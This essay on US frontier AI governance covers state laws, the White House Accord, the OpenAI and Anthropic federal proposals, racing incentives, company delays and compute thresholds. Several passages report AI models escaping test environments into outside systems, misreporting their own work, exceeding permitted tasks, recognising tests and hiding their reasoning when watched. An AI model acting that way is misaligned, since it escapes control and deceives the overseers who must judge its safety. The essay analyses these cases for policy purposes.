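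New York gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident once they have good reason to believe it happened. It also creates a supervisory office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can write detailed rules and consider further reporting requirements. Large frontier developers pay for the office and must file a statement with it identifying their owners and contacts.

The office cannot yet reject a company's framework for being too weak. New York State Senator Gounardes has introduced a bill that would require the office to set minimum standards for frameworks by July 2028. This would be a bigger change than a shorter reporting deadline, because a public body would decide how good a framework has to be.

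*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that Illinois became the first state to require yearly outside audits of frontier developers when Governor JB Pritzker signed the law on 6 July 2026. A California Assembly committee had amended an earlier version of SB 53 to require audits from 2030, giving the new AI auditing industry time to grow, but the final law left them out.

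| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first, $3 million for each later one | $1 million for the first, $3 million for each later one |
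| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |

Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor must have technical expertise in frontier model safety, or access to people who have it. The company must provide everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of its public documents, but it can require the auditor to read them on its premises and forbid notes or copies. The auditor then reports whether the company substantially complied, describes any material deviations and assesses its internal controls. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

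The audit has two serious limits. First, an auditor checks whether the company followed the law and its own framework, so if the framework allows the release of a model with weak filters, the auditor would have to report that the company complied. Second, state officials can ask for the report, but the company may redact their copy too, so they might not see the most worrying details.

A bad audit also does not stop a release. The attorney general can sue over the violations the auditor found, but the penalties are small for companies of this size. A company with $2 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million in less than five hours. All three laws probably work better through embarrassment and the fear of lawsuits than through fines.

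### Why these laws miss Model M

Model M's developer has $2 billion in revenue, so it easily passes the states' revenue test. But training M took about 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP, and the states' threshold is almost four times higher:

10^26 ÷ (2.7 × 10^25) ≈ 3.7

Even if the company's estimate were 30% too low, M would still be well under the threshold. The nine-week training run would have to last about 33 weeks on the same chips to reach it. Unless the company has trained a larger model, it is not a "frontier developer", and none of the three states requires it to have a framework, file incident reports or undergo an audit. The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP would put M in the class with the heaviest duties.

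M can substantially help someone make a biological weapon, which is close to the first danger in the states' definition of catastrophic risk. California's legislators anticipated this problem and wrote in SB 53 that models made by smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that the state might then need another law. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions, but only the legislature can change them.

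A high threshold spares smaller companies a lot of paperwork, but it protects less each year as developers get more capability from the same compute. A lower threshold, combined with a power to bring particular models under the rules after testing them, would deal with M better.

### The White House Accord

Six companies have promised to bring in outside auditors a year before Illinois requires them. President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI. Infosecurity Magazine describes the accord's four layers:

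1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, and prevent it from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix any faults.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the people running the controls and from the auditors, and makes sure the company deals with the problems they find.

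The wording about hacking came after several embarrassing disclosures. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models got from a test environment onto the internet and into other organisations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta had also disclosed testing incidents.

*AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines that officials and the companies agreed to on 3 December. By the end of December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The pledge on board review is softer, since the companies "will aim to" have a board committee meet by 31 January, according to the White House statement quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*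 (2026).

Each company hires its own auditor. The accord names no government-appointed auditor and sets no common test method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, and the companies will meet regularly to develop standards themselves. One company could hire a firm to review its documents for two weeks, while another could give an evaluator six months with its strongest model. Both could say they had kept the pledge. Stan also points out that the auditors have no deadline.

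A bad finding goes to the board committee, which is supposed to make sure the company fixes the problem. The clauses quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) do not require the company to publish the finding, tell the government or hold the model back until the problem is fixed. Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) contrasts the accord with the government review of new models that the president set up in June.

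The accord may improve on the Illinois law because its auditors are to assess whether a company's controls work as intended, while the Illinois audit is mainly about whether the company complied with the law and its own framework. Anthropic failed to notice for almost a year that its biological filters were off for some contractors, and a good outside auditor could have found such a fault much earlier.

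The record of earlier pledges is mixed. The Biden administration collected voluntary safety commitments from AI companies in 2023. After Trump won the 2024 election, FedScoop asked 16 signatories whether they would keep honouring them, and only some explicitly said yes (*Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here*). MIT Technology Review had found progress on red-teaming and cybersecurity but less on public reporting. The new accord is more specific and has deadlines, but companies that miss them face no fine.

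SB 53 might provide a small legal backstop, because it forbids frontier developers from making materially misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk. If a large developer announced that an independent auditor had approved its safeguards when no audit had taken place, California's attorney general could probably sue.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic want Congress to do

In June 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each proposed a federal law that would go well beyond the accord. They disagree about whether the government should be able to stop a release.

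OpenAI published its blueprint on 2 June. Khan (2026) reproduces much of it in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, with a critical commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. The blueprint would require CAISI, the government testing centre, to evaluate the most capable models before public release. CAISI could recommend safeguards but could not block a model. The developer would publish CAISI's findings and its own response, then decide what to do. Companies would also have yearly audits, and CAISI-certified assessors would periodically check matters such as internal use and progress towards self-improving AI.

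If CAISI missed its deadline, the company could release the model without penalty. Suppose CAISI can evaluate one model a month and must finish each evaluation within two months of submission. If four companies each submit a model on the same day, CAISI will finish two in time, and the other two can be released without a completed evaluation. Khan objects that this makes the requirement weakest when CAISI is busiest, and suggests a limited extension instead.

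OpenAI's design has a legitimate aim, as Khan accepts. Under it, an understaffed or hostile agency could not keep a product off the market by failing to finish its work, and no single official could act as a censor. But the design is weakest against the most severe dangers, because neither publishing a warning nor suing the developer afterwards will undo a biological attack.

Anthropic's proposal came eight days later. *Policy on the AI Exponential* argues that transparency is no longer enough and that governments need legal authority to block or deter dangerous releases. The full framework, Anthropic (2026), would have developers test their own models and regularly engage at least one independent evaluator, who would publish a review of the developer's latest risk report.

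A government agency could act in four situations:

- the company had not completed or published the required reports and evaluations
- the evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest
- the evaluator did not get enough time or access
- the company's risk assessment or the outside evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe, even with the safeguards on.

The agency could seek fines, a ban on releasing further models until the company fixed the problem and, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use.

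| | OpenAI's proposal | Anthropic's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Which companies does it cover? | Developers of the most capable models, with no figure given | Those that train a model above 10^25 FLOP and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research |
| Who tests? | The developer, CAISI and certified outside assessors | The developer and an independent evaluator, perhaps with a government body later |
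| Can a bad result stop a release? | No | Yes, if lawmakers adopt the agency powers |
| What if the tester runs out of time? | The company may release the model | Too little time for the evaluator counts as a violation |
| Who hears appeals? | There is no blocking decision to appeal | The courts |
| What happens to state laws? | Congress would override those that cover the same risks | Congress could override some of them, but only with a law at least as strong |

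Anthropic proposes several limits on the agency's power. The agency might have to sue for each remedy, with a fast procedure for emergencies. It would have to hold equally capable models to the same standards, and developers could challenge its decisions in expedited court review. These limits would address several complaints about the June order against Fable, which came without published criteria or evidence.

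Another of Anthropic's suggested limits seems too strict. The agency could act only on the four violations, not on its own assessment of a model's risk. If an intelligence service knew a foreign group was already using a model to prepare an attack, and the outside evaluator had found nothing wrong, the agency would have no grounds to intervene under this law. Congress could allow an exception for classified evidence and let a judge examine it in private.

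The power to block is also less certain than Anthropic's summary implies, because the framework presents its agency powers as "possible approaches" and suggests that lawmakers could start with something lighter. A legislature could follow much of Anthropic's advice and still end up with a system close to OpenAI's. Anthropic proposes a 15-day deadline for incident reports, which is longer than New York's or Illinois's. But it would count any theft of a covered model's weights as an incident, even if nobody got hurt, which is a clear improvement on the state laws.

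### Is this like certifying an aircraft?

Quartz reports that Amodei compares AI with cars, aircraft and medicines in the essay accompanying Anthropic's proposal. These products are essential but can kill many people, so governments impose binding safety rules on them. Khan describes Anthropic's plan as a testing regime in the style of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft.

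The comparison with aviation supports the central argument for shared control. Boeing knows far more about its aircraft than any passenger does, but it can't approve a new airliner for passengers on its own. The FAA must certify the design first, and it can ground the fleet later if something goes wrong.

Anthropic's proposal is closer to the power to ground aircraft than to certification, because companies would not need approval before each launch. They would publish a report on a model's tests when they released it, and a broader risk report every six months. The agency would review the reports and could restrict the model or block the company's next one, but it could not withdraw weights that had already been published.

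AI is also much harder to test than aircraft. Engineers can bend a wing until it breaks and compare the result with an agreed safety margin, but Khan notes that there is no accepted way to measure loss of control or AI's progress in improving itself. A model's developer also has to consider whether the model would be useful to a clever criminal, which an aircraft maker doesn't have to rule out for its product.

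Certification can fail even in a mature industry. The FAA let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft crashed, killing 346 people, before regulators grounded the fleet in March 2019. A power to block is much less useful if the regulator relies on the manufacturer to tell it when to use it.

### Who should pay the auditor?

Developers that hire and pay their auditors will influence them even without a bribe, because an evaluator who writes a harsh report can expect to lose next year's contract. A large accounting firm has thousands of clients and can afford to lose one. Khan estimates that there are roughly five frontier developers, so an AI auditor that upset one could lose a fifth of its possible customers.

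Illinois bars the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the audit's result. These rules prevent an explicit deal for a favorable result, but the auditor can still hope to be rehired, since the developer chooses the auditor every year.

Anthropic's framework contains stronger protections. The government could rate evaluators on the rigour of their public reasoning, then assign highly rated ones to developers at random. Developers could pay into a common fund, so that no evaluator depended on one customer. Evaluators might have to wait before taking a job at a developer. They could publish criticisms of both a developer's report and its conduct, as long as they protected confidential details.

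Assigning evaluators at random and paying them from a common fund would do the most good, particularly together. The developer could no longer choose a lenient evaluator or reward one with another contract. Neither measure solves the shortage of qualified people, many of whom have worked at the companies they would be judging or may want to work there later.

Khan suggests that the government could do the assessments itself. Private assessors make sense when there are too many products for officials to check, but five developers may be few enough. Government testers do not need a company to rehire them, and they can see classified information. However, the government would struggle to match the companies' salaries, and an administration with a grudge could pressure its testers. It seems safest to have government testers and randomly assigned outside evaluators examine the same model. Any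 disagreement between them would at least be hard to hide.

### Model M and a power to block

Anthropic's proposal would cover Model M, which is above 10^25 FLOP, if at least $500 million of its developer's $2 billion in revenue comes from AI. Suppose the developer releases M on its own servers with filters on biology questions, and the independent evaluator gets past those filters in two days and reports that M still poses a significant risk of catastrophe.

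The agency could ask a court to order the company to block those biology questions. If the danger looked imminent, the agency might impose the restriction at once, but the restriction would lapse after a set period unless the court upheld it. The company could argue that rivals' models gave the same help, and the agency would have to explain why it had not acted against them. Most of M's customers could keep using it in the meantime, which Fable's users could not do in June.

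Under OpenAI's proposal, CAISI would test M before launch if Congress set the threshold low enough to include it. If CAISI warned that the filters were too weak, the company could publish the warning and still release M, though it would be taking a large legal and commercial risk.

Neither plan would help much if the developer published M's weights before anyone had finished checking the model. Lawmakers could keep Anthropic's lighter approach for hosted models but bar companies from publishing a covered model's weights until an outside evaluation is complete and the agency has had time to go to court.

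### Congress and the states

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and will take control in January 2027, but a new law would normally still need President Trump's signature. By early December, Congress had not passed a law on frontier models or overridden the three state laws.

The most developed congressional proposal is the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026. Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* reports that it includes mandatory independent audits. The draft would override state and local laws on AI development but preserve those on deployment. That distinction could be hard to apply to SB 53, which requires companies to explain how they manage risk both when building a model and when deciding whether to release it.

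The White House has its own National Policy Framework for AI, which AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026) listed as a proposal in July. Trump had already signed an executive order against state AI regulation in December 2025. Hochul signed the RAISE Act days later, National Law Review reports, and Illinois passed its law the following year. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so the companies must still comply with the state laws unless Congress or a court decides otherwise.

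Companies fairly object to having to satisfy several states at once, but that burden could be reduced without overriding the states' laws. California and New York can already accept federal incident reports that meet equivalent standards. Illinois can accept compliance with federal rules in place of its own, but only if those rules also require independent audits.

Khan worries mainly about a gap between state and federal oversight. Congress can cancel state laws on the day a federal act takes effect, but CAISI may need years to hire experts and develop its tests. Until then, developers would face neither the state duties nor a working federal check. Anthropic's condition that the federal law be at least as strong as the state laws would not fully prevent this, because a strong law can take effect before anyone is able to enforce it. Congress could avoid the gap by keeping the state laws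 in force until CAISI, or whichever body it chooses, has begun evaluating models.

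## Do companies keep their own limits under competition?

Until Congress passes an enforceable law, American developers will mostly have to restrain themselves. They have delayed or withheld several models, sometimes at real expense. Critics expect this restraint to fail whenever a rival threatens to get ahead, and many of the people building the models share that worry. In July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier developers signed an open letter asking the US government to support international work on ways to deliberately slow AI development. The letter, reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, describes "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter.

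### Why both companies ship

Suppose Model M's developer and one rival have each finished a model, and both models' filters need six more weeks of work. Each company can wait or ship now. The table shows what each outcome is worth to the two companies, in arbitrary units, with the value to Model M's developer listed first.

| | Rival waits | Rival ships |
|---|---|---|
| **M's developer waits** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
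| **M's developer ships** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If the rival waits, M's developer gets 3 by waiting and 4 by shipping. If the rival ships, it gets 1 by waiting and 2 by shipping. Shipping is better in both cases, and the rival faces the same choice. So both ship and get 2 each, although each would have gotten 3 if both had waited. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and it can happen even when neither company is reckless.

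Now suppose a law imposes a penalty of 2 on any company that ships early. If the rival waits, shipping is worth 4 − 2 = 2, which is less than the 3 from waiting. If the rival ships, shipping is worth 2 − 2 = 0, which is less than the 1 from waiting. Each company now does better by waiting, whatever the other does.

Any penalty above 1 would be enough to make the company prefer waiting if it were certain to pay. If the regulator catches only half of the violations, a penalty of 2 costs the company 1 on average, so it no longer has that preference. Real fines may be much too small. If one unit is worth $100 million, California's maximum of $1 million per violation is a hundredth of a unit.

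The companies could also solve the problem without a regulator. M's developer could bind itself to wait if the rival waits and to ship if the rival ships. The rival could then no longer get 4 by shipping alone. It would get 3 by waiting and 2 by shipping, so it would wait.

This works only if each company can check on the other. A public launch is easy to see, but a company could secretly continue training or skip the safety work it promised. Let *p* be the chance that M's developer discovers the cheating in time to respond. A rival that cheats can then expect:

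2*p* + 4(1 − *p*) = 4 − 2*p*

That is less than 3 only if *p* is greater than one half, so a promise that outsiders can rarely check gives little assurance.

The companies will face the same choice with every new model, which helps them keep their limits. A company that cheats gains 1 now but could lose 1 with each later model, because its rival stops waiting. This threat is weaker if a company thinks its next model will put it permanently ahead, for example by automating AI research.

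The example's most important omission is harm to everyone else. Suppose each early release causes 3 units of harm to outsiders on average. When both companies ship, they gain 4 in total and outsiders lose 6. If each company instead gained 3.5 when both ship, neither would want an agreement to wait, since waiting is worth only 3, but outsiders would still lose 6. A deal between companies therefore protects the public only when waiting is also better for the companies.

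The example also ignores customers who would benefit from an early release and any reward for a reputation for caution. It has only two companies, equally far along, while real developers have several rivals, some of them in China. Amodei's "Race to the Top" argument amounts to a claim that the reward for caution is large. If recruits and customers prefer careful companies strongly enough to add more than 1 to the value of waiting, developers will wait even without a penalty.

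### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic described competition in much the same way when it dropped its general commitment to pause. An appendix to its current policy keeps three narrower commitments, each for a different competitive situation. Two can require a delay, and both apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the company's threshold for automated AI research.

One duty applies when Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. Anthropic must then delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. The duty ends once the company no longer believes it has a significant lead.

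Another promise is close to the one in the example. If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety argument, it will match their overall level of protection and delay until it does. The promise doesn't apply if even one of those competitors is too careless to make that argument, or too secretive for Anthropic to have strong evidence that it can.

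Under the remaining commitment, if a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything.

None of this requires a delay in a close race against a careless rival, which is when outsiders most need one. Close races are common. According to Mathur, Amodei describes the leading American companies as often only a few months apart. Anthropic can still choose to pause, but outsiders can't require it to.

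Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, points out that OpenAI's 2025 framework allows it to relax its safety requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar protections. This is understandable, since strict safeguards on one model achieve less when criminals can use another. But if two companies have such a clause and each suspects the other of neglecting safety, both may weaken their safeguards.

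Outside evaluators could reduce that suspicion. Anthropic has given METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture "employee-like access", according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026). OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but it may not ask for removals simply because a finding is unfavourable.

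In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that they have less access than Altman pledged in September. Their first assignments concern alignment and safeguards, and nobody has asked them to tell a rival whether OpenAI is keeping a promise to wait.

### How much the written limits commit companies to

It is hard to catch a company breaking a vague limit. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a paper by researchers at SaferAI, examines how specific the limits are and grades the frameworks of twelve companies. Its 65 weighted criteria are adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks and how it organises its decisions. The researchers scored each company on each criterion, giving 780 scores in all, and included their reasons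 and the passages behind each score.

Of the twelve companies, Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that adopted the best practice among the twelve on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. Each of those practices was already in the framework of at least one company that was competing with the others, so competition alone can't explain why most frameworks lack them.

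The gap was widest for governance, where the best available practices would earn 75% and the median company scored 20%. No company reached 25% for defining how much risk it would accept. Most used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps, including pausing development. Some commitments had also become weaker from one version to the next without a clear justification. Several companies measure their risk relative to competitors, so standards could fall across the industry without any company appearing worse than the rest.

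The researchers graded companies' written frameworks rather than their behaviour, so a company with a poor framework may still act responsibly. They did the grading in 2025, when Anthropic's policy still included its general commitment to pause. The low scores show how far companies could relax their safeguards without breaking their own limits, but they aren't evidence that companies break those limits.

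### OpenAI and the Astra models

A company's restraint is good evidence of its commitment to its limits only if the company gave up something it wanted. In September 2026, Altman told staff that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, notes that OpenAI was also short of computing power at the time. Demand for its Astra model was so high that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. Altman may have been sincere, but a joint pause might also have let OpenAI move chips from training to paying customers without losing ground to its rivals.

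OpenAI provided better evidence on 28 September, when it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and in some tests did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also went beyond the tasks it had permission to do, without checking back for instructions. According to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had done worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations. The article calls the decision a rare case of a major developer shelving a model on safety grounds.

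OpenAI gave up a launch in ChatGPT and Codex, its coding product, and the news came out the day before its annual developer conference. The decision also had commercial advantages. Customers don't want an agent that misreports its own work, and OpenAI was already selling GPT-6 Astra. After the intrusion at Hugging Face and a breach of an Australian health database, another incident would also have been expensive. The gap was short because OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

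The failures Jain described fall outside the three kinds of dangerous ability in OpenAI's framework. This means OpenAI stopped a release that its published thresholds did not clearly forbid. That is to its credit, but outsiders could not have predicted the decision from the rules and can't count on OpenAI to repeat it.

About a week earlier, OpenAI had paused training of its top models on tasks involving external tools. In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI says that its September training pause hurt its competitive position and that it acted without knowing what standards its rivals were applying. If so, OpenAI waited without any promise from its competitors, contrary to the prediction in the two-company example.

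The release of GPT-6 Astra earlier in September suggests the opposite. OpenAI tightened security around the model before releasing it, but Rodriguez reports that Astra recognised about half the time that it was being tested, and wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI that they couldn't determine whether the model was safe, and the company released it anyway.

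These decisions suggest that OpenAI will hold back a model that clearly fails a test, but may release one when the tests are inconclusive. Inconclusive results will probably become more common as models get better at recognising tests.

### Anthropic's delays

In February 2025, Anthropic's safety staff warned Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was about to launch, might help people make biological weapons. Amodei was closing an investment round that valued the company at more than $61 billion, and competitors were rushing to release their own models. Despite this pressure, he delayed the launch for nearly a week of tests, which showed that the model was less capable than staff had feared. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which relays a Bloomberg report, says he found the decision "painful".

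Anthropic held Mythos back for much longer. Amodei wrote in October 2026 that keeping the model from general release between February and June had probably lost the company much of its lead of several months. Anthropic could bear this more easily than a company in second place, and it earned some money from approved users in the meantime, but losing months of a lead is still a substantial sacrifice.

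On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay training by at least six weeks, moving the start from November to January. He said the company would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety and security by then. Anthropic was also holding back the general release of new frontier models until it improved its filters against misuse, and had limited its own staff's use of one model while it strengthened monitoring. The hold on releases may well cost more than the training delay, because it keeps finished products from customers, while the delay affects a model that would not have gone on sale for some time.

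Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see training begin. The company had already told investors in October that it was delaying training of a new model by more than a month. A false statement in a share prospectus carries legal risk, so the blogger accepts that Anthropic did postpone something. But its commercial launches continued, with Opus 5.5 in September and Fable 5.2 in November.

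Investors did not seem worried about the delay. Anthropic's shares, which were listed on 19 November, rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Index funds had to buy the shares that day, so the rise doesn't prove that investors liked the delay, but it makes it hard to argue that the announcement hurt the company.

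The six-week delay will probably do little to postpone dangerous AI, because Anthropic's other research continues. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives a model-based estimate from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that dangerous capabilities will arrive a median of only two to three days later. Lifland thinks this is slightly too low.

Anthropic's experiment with a waiting period might achieve more. For 14 days after training a new frontier model, the company will not use it for research on making future models more capable. Lifland expects that keeping this up throughout a period of rapid automation would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence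 by 37 days. They explain that research would continue with the best model already in use, which is only slightly weaker. All these figures depend on uncertain assumptions about how quickly AI can improve itself.

Part of the delay's purpose was to give Anthropic time to strengthen security around its weights, which it is now doing. Mathur reports that Anthropic's staff have repaired over 18,000 security flaws that they found in the company's own systems. If that work prevents a theft, the delay will have been worthwhile even if dangerous abilities arrive almost as soon as they would have without it.

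### When an agreement to wait may be illegal

A promise between competitors can solve the two-company problem, but it may also be illegal. In September 2026, Amodei called on AI developers in the United States and other democracies to coordinate on a slower pace. Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind soon expressed support. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press, they considered this public support an illegal agreement among competitors.

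The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts are especially hostile to competitors who agree to limit what they sell, because customers then pay more or get less. An agreement between AI companies to delay a new model by two months looks like such a limit to a customer who wants it now. A safety motive may not be a defence. In 1978, the Supreme Court ruled against an engineering society that had banned competitive bidding, although the society argued that price competition would lead to dangerous work.

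The subscribers still have to prove an agreement. Companies can lawfully make the same decision independently, and executives who praise a rival's essay have not necessarily agreed to anything. The case looks weak on the public record, particularly since Anthropic and OpenAI both kept releasing models that autumn. But fear of such lawsuits could discourage companies from exchanging the details needed to verify a promise, such as when each plans to train its next model.

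Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said that safety work did not need to wait for one. Altman is right about work such as sharing test methods or warning each other about jailbreaks, which companies can do without discussing launch dates. The White House Accord already expects them to develop common standards. But Amodei is right to worry about promises on when to train or release models, which are much riskier legally and would change the outcome in the example.

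A waiver for such promises would need close supervision, because companies that may lawfully agree to delay a dangerous model could use the same meetings to delay a cheap one. A penalty set by law avoids this problem, because a company that obeys a statute has made no deal with its rivals. Legislators can also consider the harm to outsiders that companies ignore in a private deal. However, Alberto reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins".

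### Evidence that would settle the dispute

Most of these cases fit either view, because the companies chose the dates, ran many of the tests and explained the decisions themselves. A developer could improve the evidence by telling an outside evaluator in advance when it plans to train and release a model and what its conditions are for going ahead. The evaluator could later publish any change and the reason for it.

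With enough of these records, researchers could compare how long a company delays when it is well ahead with how long it delays when a rival has just overtaken it. If the delays are about the same, the developers' case is strong. If they disappear when rivals are close, the company's limits depend on having a lead. Anthropic held Mythos back for a long time when it believed it was months ahead, which fits the critics' account, but one case can't establish a pattern.

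Researchers should compare when companies loosen their safety frameworks with those companies' test results and their rivals' launches. If a company raised a threshold just before crossing it, without new evidence about the danger, that would count heavily against self-regulation.

The best evidence that companies keep their own limits under competition would be a case where a company kept a finished, profitable model off the market for months after a rival had released an equivalent, and outsiders confirmed that safety was the reason. None of the cases above meets that standard.

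Anthropic may provide an early test in January 2027. Suppose its embedded evaluators report that the security work is unfinished just as OpenAI releases a stronger model. Critics will have to take Anthropic's promises more seriously if it keeps delaying training, but if it starts anyway, they will have an example of the broken promise they have been predicting. If the work is finished on time, we will learn very little about how competition affects a company's limits.

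## Can governments judge well, quickly and fairly?

If companies can't always stop themselves, a public authority could stop them. Developers object that officials will pick the wrong models, take too long and treat some companies better than others. Evidence supports each objection, but how serious each one is depends on the government.

### Why lawmakers chose training compute

A law has to identify the models it covers, preferably before they are finished. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes useful thresholds as compromises between what deserves scrutiny and what regulators can measure.

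Training compute seemed a good compromise. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) explains that large training runs need scarce chips and a lot of energy, so officials can tell who is preparing one. For several years, more compute also produced better models fairly predictably. A compute threshold therefore put the burden on a few rich companies and left users and small firms alone.

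The link between training compute and capability weakened in September 2024, when OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons through a problem before answering and does better on many tasks when it has more computing time to reason. That same month, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, which would have set a threshold of 10^26 operations. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) point out in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that o1-mini, the small version of o1, beat many leading models at coding but was almost certainly under that threshold. A year later, GPT-5 took less compute to train than its predecessor GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*.

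*Beyond Training* (2026) estimates that an ability requiring 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers immediately might require only 10^24 in one that reasons at length or makes many attempts. None of the legal thresholds it reviews counts the computing used for this extra reasoning or these extra attempts.

A law could try to count both. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) suggests a weighted sum of logarithms:

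score = *a* × log(training compute) + *b* × log(compute at time of use)

Because the score is logarithmic, each tenfold increase in training or inference compute adds a fixed amount to it. But the developer knows only the training compute in advance. Someone who downloads the weights can run the model for a minute or a week, so the same model would have a different score for each user. Regulators would have to assume an inference budget, such as the most a serious criminal group could afford.

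### How quickly the threshold goes out of date

Better methods also reduce the training compute that a given ability requires. Suppose an ability takes 10^25 FLOP to train today and the requirement falls threefold each year. After two years, it is:

10^25 ÷ 3^2 ≈ 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP

A developer could then train an equally capable model with about a ninth of the compute that triggers the EU's presumption of systemic risk.

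The threefold rate comes from a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues, which *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives as 2.83 times a year. Ho's best guess in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) is much higher, at about tenfold a year including post-training, with an 80% chance that the rate is between twofold and fiftyfold. The table applies these rates to the same ability and to Model M, whose training took 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP.

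| Yearly fall in compute needed | Compute for a 10^25 FLOP ability after two years | Time until a model equal to M needs less than 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 2.5 × 10^24 | 17 months |
| 3-fold | 1.1 × 10^24 | 11 months |
| 10-fold (best guess) | 1 × 10^23 | 5 months |
| 50-fold | 4 × 10^21 | 3 months |

By Ho's best guess, two years after a model is trained with 10^25 FLOP, matching its ability would take only about a third more compute than the European Commission's worked example of a small model with 3.8 billion parameters.

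These figures are very uncertain because companies rarely disclose their training compute and benchmarks quickly become too easy. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gets 60-fold a year from a weighted average and 16-fold from the median of the same data. Some improvements also help most at large scale, so a small developer may save less than the averages suggest. In one comparison that Ho describes, a modern design needed 6.3 times less compute than an older one in a tiny training run, but 26 times less in a run 30 times larger.

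Even at the slowest of these rates, though, a new model as capable as M would fall below the EU's threshold within a year and a half. Lawmakers can lower the threshold, but *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that this would eventually stop working. If a single consumer graphics chip were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model, officials could no longer find the people doing it.

A fixed threshold also covers more and more models that are no longer at the frontier. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that the largest training runs probably use more than 10^26 FLOP and that compute for the biggest models has grown about fivefold a year. Two more years at that rate would take the largest runs to 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP, or 250 times the EU's threshold.

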